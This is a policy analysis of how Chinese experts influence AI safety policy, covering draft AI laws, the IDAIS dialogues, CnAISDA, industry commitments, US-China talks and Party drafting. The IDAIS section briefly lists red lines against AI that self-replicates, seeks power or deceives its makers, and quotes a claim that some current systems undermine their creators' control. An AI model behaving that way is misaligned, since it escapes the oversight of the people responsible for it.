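For a time, a national AI law seemed likely. At the end of May 2023, the State Council's legislative plan for the year included preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law, according to *China* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sheehan's 2023 paper reported that Chinese scholars expected the law to build on the existing regulations and complete the regulatory system. The State Council included the draft law again in its 2024 plan.

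In 2025 the State Council stopped naming a specific AI law and referred instead to advancing legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one law, several laws or only amendments to other laws. AI legislation remains on the legislature's own work plans, but there is still no official draft. The Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the same pro-growth policy that softened the 2023 measures, and says that China chose to change its existing rules incrementally.

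In spring 2026, Concordia AI considered it unclear whether or when a general AI law would appear. An entry in a legislative plan was never a firm promise, so the 2025 change is better described as a loss of priority than a cancellation.

Before there was an official text, a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023, less than three months after the State Council's announcement, according to DigiChina. The team has updated it several times since. The model law proposes a dedicated AI regulator and a licensing system for high-risk activities, according to The Legal 500. It would also place special duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

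A second group, formed around the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, in 2024. The drafters included Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law and Zhang Linghan. The draft sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse of AI. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and would protect works that people create with AI's help. AI companies would probably welcome these provisions, although the draft also adds new burdens.

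Neither draft has legal force, but both are useful records of what influential legal scholars would propose if the legislature asked them. Some of these scholars also advise the government.

### Extreme risks in the scholars' proposals

Both groups gave more attention to extreme risks in early 2026. The Academy of Social Sciences team published an outline of ten main changes for version 4.0 of its model law. One would address the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models by requiring developers to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control or a chain of failures. Another would extend these duties to AI agents. The team had not released the full text when Concordia AI reported on the outline, so it was unclear which models the duties would cover and what would happen to developers who ignored them.

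At about the same time, the group at the China University of Political Science and Law published an article on ten research topics in AI law. They wrote that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and named misuse and loss of control among the dangers. They wanted the law to include safety standards for frontier AI, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks. Chinese state media reposted the article widely, which suggests that officials found it acceptable but not that they had adopted it.

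The two groups may be converging. According to Concordia AI, the university group has invited experts from outside its core team, many of whom also helped write the Academy's model law. The groups' agreement in 2026 is therefore less impressive than if they had worked separately.

The Academy team's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats what Xi had told the Politburo about a year earlier, in April 2025, so the scholars do not seem to have introduced the idea to the leadership. Legal scholars may well have favored these measures for longer, but using the leadership's own words also makes a proposal safer to publish and easier for an official to accept. The scholars added to Xi's general instruction by turning it into duties for particular companies and explicitly linking it to loss of control.

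Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University's law school made a more distinctive proposal. They argue that open-source models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a sudden jump in capability could quickly change this. They want China to set up a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would assess such models and place each in one of three tiers, depending on its abilities and how far it could spread. If the government created such a centre, researchers could trace the idea to a published source much more confidently than they can trace a call for early warning.

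### Why a general law is harder to obtain

In 2023 the CAC had already decided to regulate chatbots, and scholars helped it write a rule that companies could follow. Most of the changes took little away from the CAC because it kept its control over political content. A general law raises harder questions, including which agency would be in charge. The Academy of Social Sciences team proposes a dedicated regulator, which would presumably take work from the CAC and several ministries and so give them all a reason to object. No agency has publicly opposed the law on these grounds, so this is only a likely explanation.

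It also matters whether proposals would demand more or less of the AI industry. In 2023 scholars mostly asked the state to demand less of an industry that leaders wanted to expand, and Baidu and probably the economic planners supported them. Licensing, liability and duties to prevent catastrophe would demand more. Some companies might accept them in return for clear rules on copyright, but they have less reason to lobby for the whole package.

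Officials can also regulate AI without a general law. Sheehan describes China's method as iterative, meaning that agencies issue another regulation when one proves inadequate. The CAC finalised its deep synthesis rules only five days before ChatGPT appeared, and it had new draft rules ready by the following April. The legislature could hardly have replaced a law that quickly. Chinese regulators have accepted some uncertainty for companies in return for this flexibility.

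Legislators have so far settled for adding one article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state is to support AI research and the building of data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety/security supervision.

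The article gives AI safety a place in national law, but it contains almost nothing specific to the scholars' drafts. Legislators did not create a regulator, require licences, say who is liable for harm or mention loss of control. The reference to monitoring risks matches the scholars' proposals, but it also matches Xi's speech six months earlier. The article on AI lists what the state should promote and supervise, and sets no penalty. The amended law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, but for breaches of other cybersecurity duties.

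## International scientific dialogue and diplomacy

Chinese experts also influence officials through their contacts abroad. A joint statement with famous foreign scientists gives Chinese experts evidence and wording to use at home, and suggests to officials that the concern is respectable. China needs people who can discuss AI risk at international meetings, and its diplomats need positions to take there. Experts who know the foreign debate can join those discussions and supply the positions.

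Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of this process in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which draws on dozens of interviews. They conclude that international meetings and statements helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. In their account, it was enough that Chinese leaders wanted a place in the discussion, and foreigners did not have to persuade them that AI was dangerous.

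### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Senior scientists from China and elsewhere meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. By mid-2026 they had met five times, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

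| Meeting | Chinese participants included | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Yaqin | Governments should restrain reckless competition and create an international coordination process |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or assists with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks |
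| Venice, September 2024 | Yao | Developers should show their own authorities that a system will not cross the red lines; countries should plan for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Xue, Fu Ying | Safety assurance from developers; red lines that others can verify; research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Yaqin | States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

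In the first statement, the signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. By the Shanghai meeting, they also cited evidence from current systems, writing that some "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' control, as Concordia AI reported.

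Some participants were close to government. Fu Ying, who signed the statement in Shanghai, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists Hu Naying of CAICT. Such participants can use ideas from the meetings in their official work even if no leader reads the statement.

The red lines are the scientists' most distinctive request, because they identify particular behaviour that developers must prevent. One official text, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), has a paragraph on risk that refers to securing "the bottom line of security" but does not identify any behaviour that would cross it. The paragraph calls for laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. It is much closer to Xi's 2025 speech to the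 Politburo than to anything the scientists signed in Beijing.

Chinese policy matches some of the Venice proposals but not others. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the participants proposed incident reporting and contingency plans, and suggested that countries could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. Chinese officials also want emergency plans, but they had endorsed similar measures before the Venice meeting. No Chinese rule is publicly known to require developers to prove, before releasing a model, that it won't copy itself or deceive people.

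Wording can spread without keeping its original meaning, as the phrase "global public good" shows. In July 2024, a Chinese paper whose drafting was led by Xue Lan called AI safety a global public good. The Venice statement did the same two months later, so the idea may have passed from Chinese scholars to foreigners. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang told WAIC that AI itself should be an international public good, but he was talking mainly about sharing the technology with developing countries.

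The London declaration more closely matches a later official statement. Its signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, and three months later the WAIC chair's statement warned of potential threats to critical infrastructure. But both followed the appearance of Mythos, an American model with strong hacking abilities, so officials had an obvious reason to worry about cyberattacks whether or not they had read the declaration.

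The dialogues give participants access to officials. Geoffrey Hinton met privately with Chen Jining and a vice minister of science while visiting for the July 2025 dialogue and WAIC. Yao joined the meeting with Chen, so Hinton's fame gave a Chinese scientist another chance to raise AI safety. In the official accounts, Chen and the vice minister used language that officials had been using for years. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and the vice minister said that China attached great importance to both.

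### Bletchley and the scientific panels

The United Kingdom invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite controversy at home. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintended, from the most capable models. The declaration also commits signatories to cooperate on research and risk assessment, according to China Daily.

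China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence that its leaders agreed with the declaration's warning about AI. The declaration imposed no penalties and required no change to China's domestic rules. Refusing to sign would have left Western governments to define AI safety without China, weeks after Xi announced his own Global AI Governance Initiative.

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official gives a similar explanation of Beijing's later decision to discuss AI with Washington. The official recalls that China showed no interest at first, but changed its mind after realising that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead and that talking had "little downside". That reasoning also fits Bletchley, although the official was not describing it. Chinese leaders may have had several motives, and the text they signed cannot show which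 mattered most.

Bletchley had more influence through the institutes and the report that came out of it. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes there, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy. Britain also asked Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. The report's lead writer, Stephen Clare, told China Daily that the aim was "a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI.

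China has a nominee on the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the report also lists Yao and Zhang Yaqin. Zeng Yi was China's nominee for the first edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI joined that edition's writing team. But the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, so taking part does not commit China to the report's findings.

The report has since reached Chinese foreign policy advisers. On 13 May 2026, as President Donald Trump arrived in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published an essay on China-US relations. CICIR is a state think tank that foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay cites the report to argue that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly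 and that managing its risks is a global problem. The essay also warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies.

This is unusually good evidence because CICIR, unlike Party texts, named its source. It shows that a think tank whose job is to advise the state drew on an international assessment that had Chinese advisers. But CICIR used the material to argue that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective governance, a conclusion Chinese leaders might like even if they doubted the scientific warning.

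The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business (not the Wang Jian who proposed the coastal strategy in 1987). Neither is known mainly for warning about extreme risk.

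China had supported the early launch of the panel in an action plan released at WAIC in July 2025. It generally prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where extreme risk competes with other subjects for attention. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group consulted before the UN's summer 2026 AI dialogue that ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Diplomats who want those governments' support therefore have a reason to talk more about access to AI than about loss of control.

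### How Chinese experts built a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest institutional result of these foreign contacts. Its founders wanted a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer and his coauthors call them policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who use their connections and reputation to promote an idea until the government accepts it.

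Four people stand out in their account. Yao brought scientific prestige, and Xue brought experience advising the government. Zeng Yi had contacts at the UN and ran a safety institute in Beijing. Fu Ying, who now leads an international security centre at Tsinghua University, knew how the foreign ministry worked. She became the association's main public advocate, although she does not appear on its website.

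The idea of an institute became public in June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it on a panel at a Beijing conference. Several Chinese participants responded enthusiastically. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July the Party's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, which some experts took as a sign that the leadership might support an institute.

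Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent it. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a network of existing bodies, a structure that Canada, France and India had also chosen. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last belongs to the industry ministry and had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest the center may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry.

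Organizing CnAISDA as a network meant the government did not have to choose between the rival groups, but it also left the new body with few resources. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA can represent China abroad, convene experts and advise officials, but it has no known power to inspect a model, require a test or delay a release. Some members test models, but they did so before they joined.

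The document CnAISDA presented in Paris went further than most official Chinese texts by calling for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A body with government support had thus taken up the red lines from the Beijing dialogue, the closest any distinctive IDAIS request has come to official adoption. But Yao and Xue belonged to both IDAIS and CnAISDA, so they may simply have repeated their own proposal through CnAISDA.

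Fu said that the association had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission did so at WAIC. A month earlier, Singer and his coauthors had guessed that the commission might be the association's sponsor, which Huo's appearance makes more plausible but does not prove.

The founders also took Chinese positions abroad. In an English-language article about the launch, Fu disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models. She accepted that people could misuse such models more easily, but argued that openness made problems easier to find. This argument favours Chinese developers, who have released many of the leading open models.

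### The company commitments

CnAISDA also became a sponsor of existing voluntary safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the industry ministry's guidance, had released them in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent about their models and advance frontier safety research.

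At WAIC in July 2025, CnAISDA presented a revised version. Signatories now also promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, and take part in international discussions. The revision did not define the frontier risks and dropped an earlier mention of agents and robots. Five more companies had joined by then, including the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and the phone maker Vivo, bringing the total to 22.

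CAICT and the alliance still run the scheme. They published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to learn much about any one company. The commitments are voluntary, and without more specific descriptions outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept them.

Fewer Chinese companies have signed the international AI safety commitments than the domestic ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger action to make a model safer. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign initially, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in Paris the following February. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had not signed by mid-2025, although all three had accepted the domestic commitments. They may have preferred commitments that Chinese institutions would interpret, or they may have thought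 the domestic ones would be easier to keep, since the 2024 domestic version did not require companies to set thresholds.

### Do these bodies mainly address foreigners?

Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that CnAISDA and the dialogues exist mainly to impress foreigners. In mid-2025 CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and his coauthors, who are sympathetic to the founders, still think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions.

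The people involved also discuss extreme risk with Chinese audiences, and domestic bodies address the subject, which suggests that the warnings are not meant only for foreigners. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT gave his warning about AI and weapons of mass destruction at CnAISDA's first large event in China. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory belongs to the association, chairs TC260's AI safety working group, and TC260's Framework, whose readers are mainly Chinese, addresses extreme risks.

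The sceptic has a stronger case about CnAISDA as an organisation. A body with serious domestic work would probably have its own staff, publish test results or help regulators decide which models are safe enough to release. CnAISDA showed little sign of any of this when Singer and his coauthors wrote about it, and the revised commitments have no enforcement mechanism. It therefore looks mainly like a diplomatic body whose members have their own influence at home. Membership may add to that influence by making an expert more useful to the state, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular domestic rule.

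### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years.

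Chinese experts asked for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, and in Munich the next month Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic risks. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start a new AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China did not specify any topics in its announcement.

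Several Chinese scholars published proposals around the time of the visit. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, thought a broad agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrow, practical steps instead, partly because one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the nuclear agreement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively into" American systems of risk assessment.

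| Proposal | What the governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way to warn each other about AI incidents (Xiao, Cai) | Agreed in September |
| Technical exchanges on testing models (Xiao, Cai) | Bessent said in November that he expected them |
| Joint or parallel exercises for AI emergencies (Xiao) | No known announcement |
| Extending the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers (Sun) | No known announcement |
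| A role for developing countries (Cai) | China's foreign ministry called for a central UN role |

The dialogue started slowly. Bessent said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. In September, Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

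The White House said both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still called the channel the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The American term is therefore not evidence that China has accepted the scientists' warnings about superintelligence.

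The incident channel is the closest match between an expert proposal and an official result, but Xiao and Cai may not have been responsible for it. Bessent had pressed for such a channel in the meetings before the summit, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Experts from both countries had also been working on the idea. In July 2025, Xiao's centre, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and others held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The workshop could have prepared officials on both sides to accept the proposal, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

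The September announcement did not specify which incidents would count or when the channel would open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought the channel would need technical staff, possibly from existing safety institutions. This could give CAICT or other CnAISDA members a practical role, but neither government has announced such a role.

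Some American specialists expect little from the talks. Before a summit between the two leaders, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that only strict export controls would change its position. China's conduct in Geneva supports part of this argument. But a government could want both weaker export controls and fewer AI accidents, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents would help China even if its main interest were chips.

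On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination against AI risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the wider summit he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

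Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the AI dialogue by late November. The new Board of Trade, another product of the year's summits, had already met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trade officials have long negotiated with each other, while AI talks face the expertise-authority gap in both capitals. Asia Society warned that unless the governments close this gap, the leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process".

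## How an official Party text is written

A scientist's warning affects official policy only if someone writes it into an official text. The texts with the most authority in China are the decisions that the Party's Central Committee adopts at its plenums. The July 2024 decision, from the Third Plenum, includes a call for a system to regulate AI safety. (Official English translations call the document a "resolution".)

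The Party has published two accounts of how the drafters worked. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi (2024) presented the draft resolution to the plenum on the Politburo's behalf and described the steps taken to prepare it. Xinhua's *The formulation of the CPC's landmark reform resolution* (2024) adds dates and figures. Both accounts portray the leadership as consulting widely, so they are more reliable on the order of events than on how much anyone's advice mattered.

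### How the drafters worked

| Date | Step | Opening for experts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Politburo chose the subject and set up a drafting group; the Central Committee asked for opinions on the agenda | Suggestions through ministries, regions and other bodies |
| From December 2023 | The group began research on 38 subjects and sent out 16 teams | Advice to the 55 central departments and agencies involved |
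| 7–30 May 2024 | Selected readers made suggestions on a draft | Scholars and experts were among the readers |
| Late May 2024 | Xi held two symposiums | Scholars attended the second |
| By July 2024 | The Standing Committee had met three times to review drafts, and the Politburo twice | None on record |
| 15–18 July 2024 | The Central Committee discussed, amended and adopted the text | Some experts attended without a vote |

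Xi led the drafting group. His three deputies, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, all sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. Neither account names the officials who wrote the text.

The research stage was probably experts' best opportunity to influence the text, because it came before there was a full draft. It produced 78 reports. The group also interviewed national leaders and the heads of provinces and ministries, and Xi reviewed the report of each interview. Ministries could therefore propose subjects early and directly, as could any expert whose advice a ministry had accepted.

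By May the drafters were asking for comments on a draft. They sent it to selected Party members, including retired senior officials, and also consulted China's minor political parties, the national business federation, companies, scholars and experts. They received 1,911 suggestions and made 221 revisions. Many people may have asked for the same change, so these figures don't show what share of the suggestions was accepted.

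The text changed less at the plenum. The members split into ten groups and made 205 suggestions. On the evening of 17 July the Standing Committee agreed to 25 revisions, and two more followed the next morning before the vote. According to the plenum's communique, the experts who attended without a vote were delegates to the last Party congress.

Xi and Xinhua do not give details of this advice, list the 38 research subjects, name the scholars the drafters consulted or describe any revisions. The Party has not published the May draft either, so researchers cannot compare it with the final text as they can with the CAC's rules on generative AI.

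After the vote, the Party began explaining the text to its members. On 19 July Tang Fangyu, a deputy head of the Central Policy Research Office, told a press conference that the Decision contained more than 300 major reform measures, as Science and Technology Daily reported. The same day the Party group that leads the legislature's Standing Committee met to study the Decision and called it a "programmatic document". The public could not read the full text until 21 July, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024).

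Party organisations then had their members study the text, as they do after Politburo sessions. In August 2024, a Party office for teaching staff at Beijing Institute of Technology compiled a study pack with the Decision, the communique and Xi's explanation (党委教师工作部/人力资源部, 2024). A pack from another part of the university, *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (前沿交叉科学院党委, 2025), has the same three kinds of text for the next plenum, which dealt with the new five-year plan. Officials and academics who later write about AI have therefore often had to study the approved wording.

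### Fixed formulations

A fixed formulation (*tifa*) is a standard phrase that the Party has approved for official use. Top leaders approve the wording of Central Committee decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi edited every version of the 2024 decision, and the Standing Committee settled almost all of the last changes. For everyday use, the Party's Propaganda Department tells the media what wording to use, usually in private. It is not publicly known who first approved the standard phrases on AI safety.

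Officials normally reuse approved wording, so a new phrase in an important text is probably deliberate. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented" risks. Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that the leadership had never before used that word for AI's risks. They took the word as a sign of greater concern. They gave much less weight to the phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in the same speech, because Xi had already used it in 2018.

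In that speech Xi also asked for AI software and hardware that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控). Graham Webster, the forum's editor, explains that "independent" here means free of problematic dependence on foreigners. Readers therefore need context to interpret "controllable", which the speech uses in one phrase about the behaviour of AI systems and in another about China's supply of chips and software.

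A phrase can also matter because the drafters have moved it. Chinese regulators had required safety/security evaluations of algorithms since 2022, but mainly to stop the spread of politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content. The 2024 drafters put AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety and, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) points out, dealt with the "development and management mechanism" of generative AI elsewhere. Separating the two subjects was new at this level, though neither phrase was remarkable by itself.

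Repetition is much weaker evidence. Once a phrase is in a Central Committee decision, officials who use it may be following instructions, and scholars have their own reasons to adopt it. For example, the Chinese title of *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) repeats the AI clause almost word for word. Zhang and Li work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' institute of industrial economics, and the journal ran their article under a heading about studying the plenum. They argue that the new system is both an unavoidable response to AI risk and a way to release new economic growth.

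Zhang and Li's article is an example of economists adapting the leadership's phrase to their own subject. Treating it as an expert call for AI safety regulation that helped bring about the Decision would get the order of events backwards.

### Speeches, summaries and commentaries

Most official statements on AI go through a much shorter process than a Central Committee decision, and they differ in authority.

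| Type of text | Who produces it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | A drafting group under the Standing Committee; the Central Committee adopts it | What the leadership has collectively agreed to |
| Leader's speech | Staff and the leader; editors may revise it before publication | The leader's priorities, in his approved words |
| Meeting summary | Usually Xinhua, within a day or so | What the leadership wants the public and lower officials to know |
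| Official explainer | Party publishers and contributors whom they choose | How the Party wants its members to understand a text |
| Signed commentary | A named author and the newspaper's editors | An argument that the editors consider acceptable |

Xinhua's report on the April 2025 study session is a typical meeting summary. In the version that the Party committee of a school in Xi'an reprinted for its members (中共陕西师范大学附属中学委员会, 2025), Xinhua gave the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, one sentence. It wrote that he explained the subject and made work recommendations, but left out what he recommended. It then reported that the Politburo listened carefully and held a discussion, again without details. The rest is about Xi's remarks, which Xinhua mostly paraphrased after phrases such as "he pointed out" and "Xi Jinping stressed".

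This form makes an expert's influence almost impossible to detect. If Xi had taken an idea directly from Zheng's lecture, Xinhua would still have reported it as Xi's own. The summary may also omit a specific warning the leader gave, as happened with Xi's January 2026 speech.

Newspaper commentaries also vary in authority. An article with the byline "People's Daily commentator" represents the newspaper's own position. One such article appeared on the front page of Science and Technology Daily on 20 July 2024, beside its report on the plenum press conference. An opinion piece by an outside scholar carries less weight because the newspaper has only agreed to print it. But outside contributors can be more specific than officials, so their articles are useful evidence of how far the discussion may go.

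Official explainers are separate from the decisions they explain, though they are easy to mistake for part of them. Two Party publishing houses produced *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, which Interpret: China has translated into English. One belongs to the Propaganda Department and the other to the Organization Department, which manages the careers of officials. *100 Questions* usually quotes a phrase from the Decision and then adds its own explanations and tasks. One answer expands a single sentence about the social credit system into four reasons for it and five things to do, none of which the Central Committee adopted.

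### The clause on AI

The clause has twelve Chinese characters: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Word for word, it means "establish", "artificial intelligence", "safety/security", "supervision and regulation" and "system".

The official English text of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) includes a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the Chinese more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

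The differences are small but matter for interpretation. "Oversight" could mean little more than watching, whereas 监管 is the usual term for what a regulator does. The Chinese clause has no separate word for "ensure", so the official translation sounds more like a guarantee of safety than the original does. The translation also refers to several systems rather than one, although Chinese nouns do not normally mark the difference.

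The translators also had to choose between "safety" and "security". They wrote "safety" for AI immediately after using "cybersecurity", which suggests they saw a difference. They belong to the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature, so their choice counts for more than an outsider's. But Zhang and Li's journal translated the same Chinese term as "Security" in its English title. The institute's translators may have known what the drafters meant, or they may have chosen the word that seemed more natural in English.

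The surrounding passage gives better evidence. The clause comes under "public security governance", in a larger section on national security. The passage begins with emergency response and "disaster prevention, mitigation, and relief", then covers food and drug safety, biological risk monitoring and early warning, cybersecurity and finally AI. In his interview with Colville, Sheehan said the Decision and some later explanations put AI safety in a category with large-scale industrial safety, or used terms that officials had previously applied to major industrial accidents. He called the clause the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in a policy document at this level.

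The drafters were therefore not mainly concerned with chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers, but the passage does not make clear how large a danger they had in mind. Disasters and biological hazards can kill many people at once, which supports Sheehan's view that the clause is about large-scale threats. But food and drugs are ordinary products that regulators license and inspect, and a faulty batch usually harms a limited number of people. If the drafters saw AI as a similar kind of product, they may have meant only that it needs a regulator. None of the neighbouring subjects involves a technology that might resist its operators.

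The clause's position also suggests a source for some later language. The Decision calls for monitoring, early warning and risk prevention for biological hazards. Nine months later, Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Officials may have applied the state's standard approach to emergencies to AI without any AI scientist proposing it.

Xi drew some attention to the clause when he explained the Decision to the plenum. In the part on security, he mentioned AI oversight between the response to major public emergencies and a unified system for managing the population. He did not mention food and drug safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity, which are in the same passage of the Decision. He may have chosen AI because it was new, while the others were long-established areas of policy. He gave no reason for regulating AI and named no particular danger.

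### How officials explained the clause

The official explanations that followed gave different accounts of the danger. Sheehan compared an explainer that accompanied the Decision with an opinion article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper. The explainer referred to AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Yao and his coauthors had described. The newspaper article stressed the potential safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for technology to make "general-purpose large models" safe and controllable.

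The explainer has the higher official status, but its list was old. The State Council's 2017 AI plan had already warned that AI could change employment, infringe on privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The compilers may have reused that language because it was safe, in which case the list would be weak evidence of why the drafters added a new clause in 2024. The People's Daily article was more current and specific, but its author was interpreting the clause, and no public evidence shows that he or she helped write it.

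Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI found more concern about the future in the official study materials. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) reports that they emphasise preventing risks in advance and reducing them as much as possible. They also refer positively to the European Union's AI legislation, some American AI safety standards and the international AI safety summits that began at Bletchley Park. It is unclear whether Ng and Sheehan were describing the same text. If they were, its compilers listed familiar social problems but also approved of foreign efforts that partly addressed much larger problems.

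Ng also notes that these materials list Xi and other Standing Committee members as co-editors. Their names give the materials unusual authority, but leaders of that rank are unlikely to have written the AI entry themselves.

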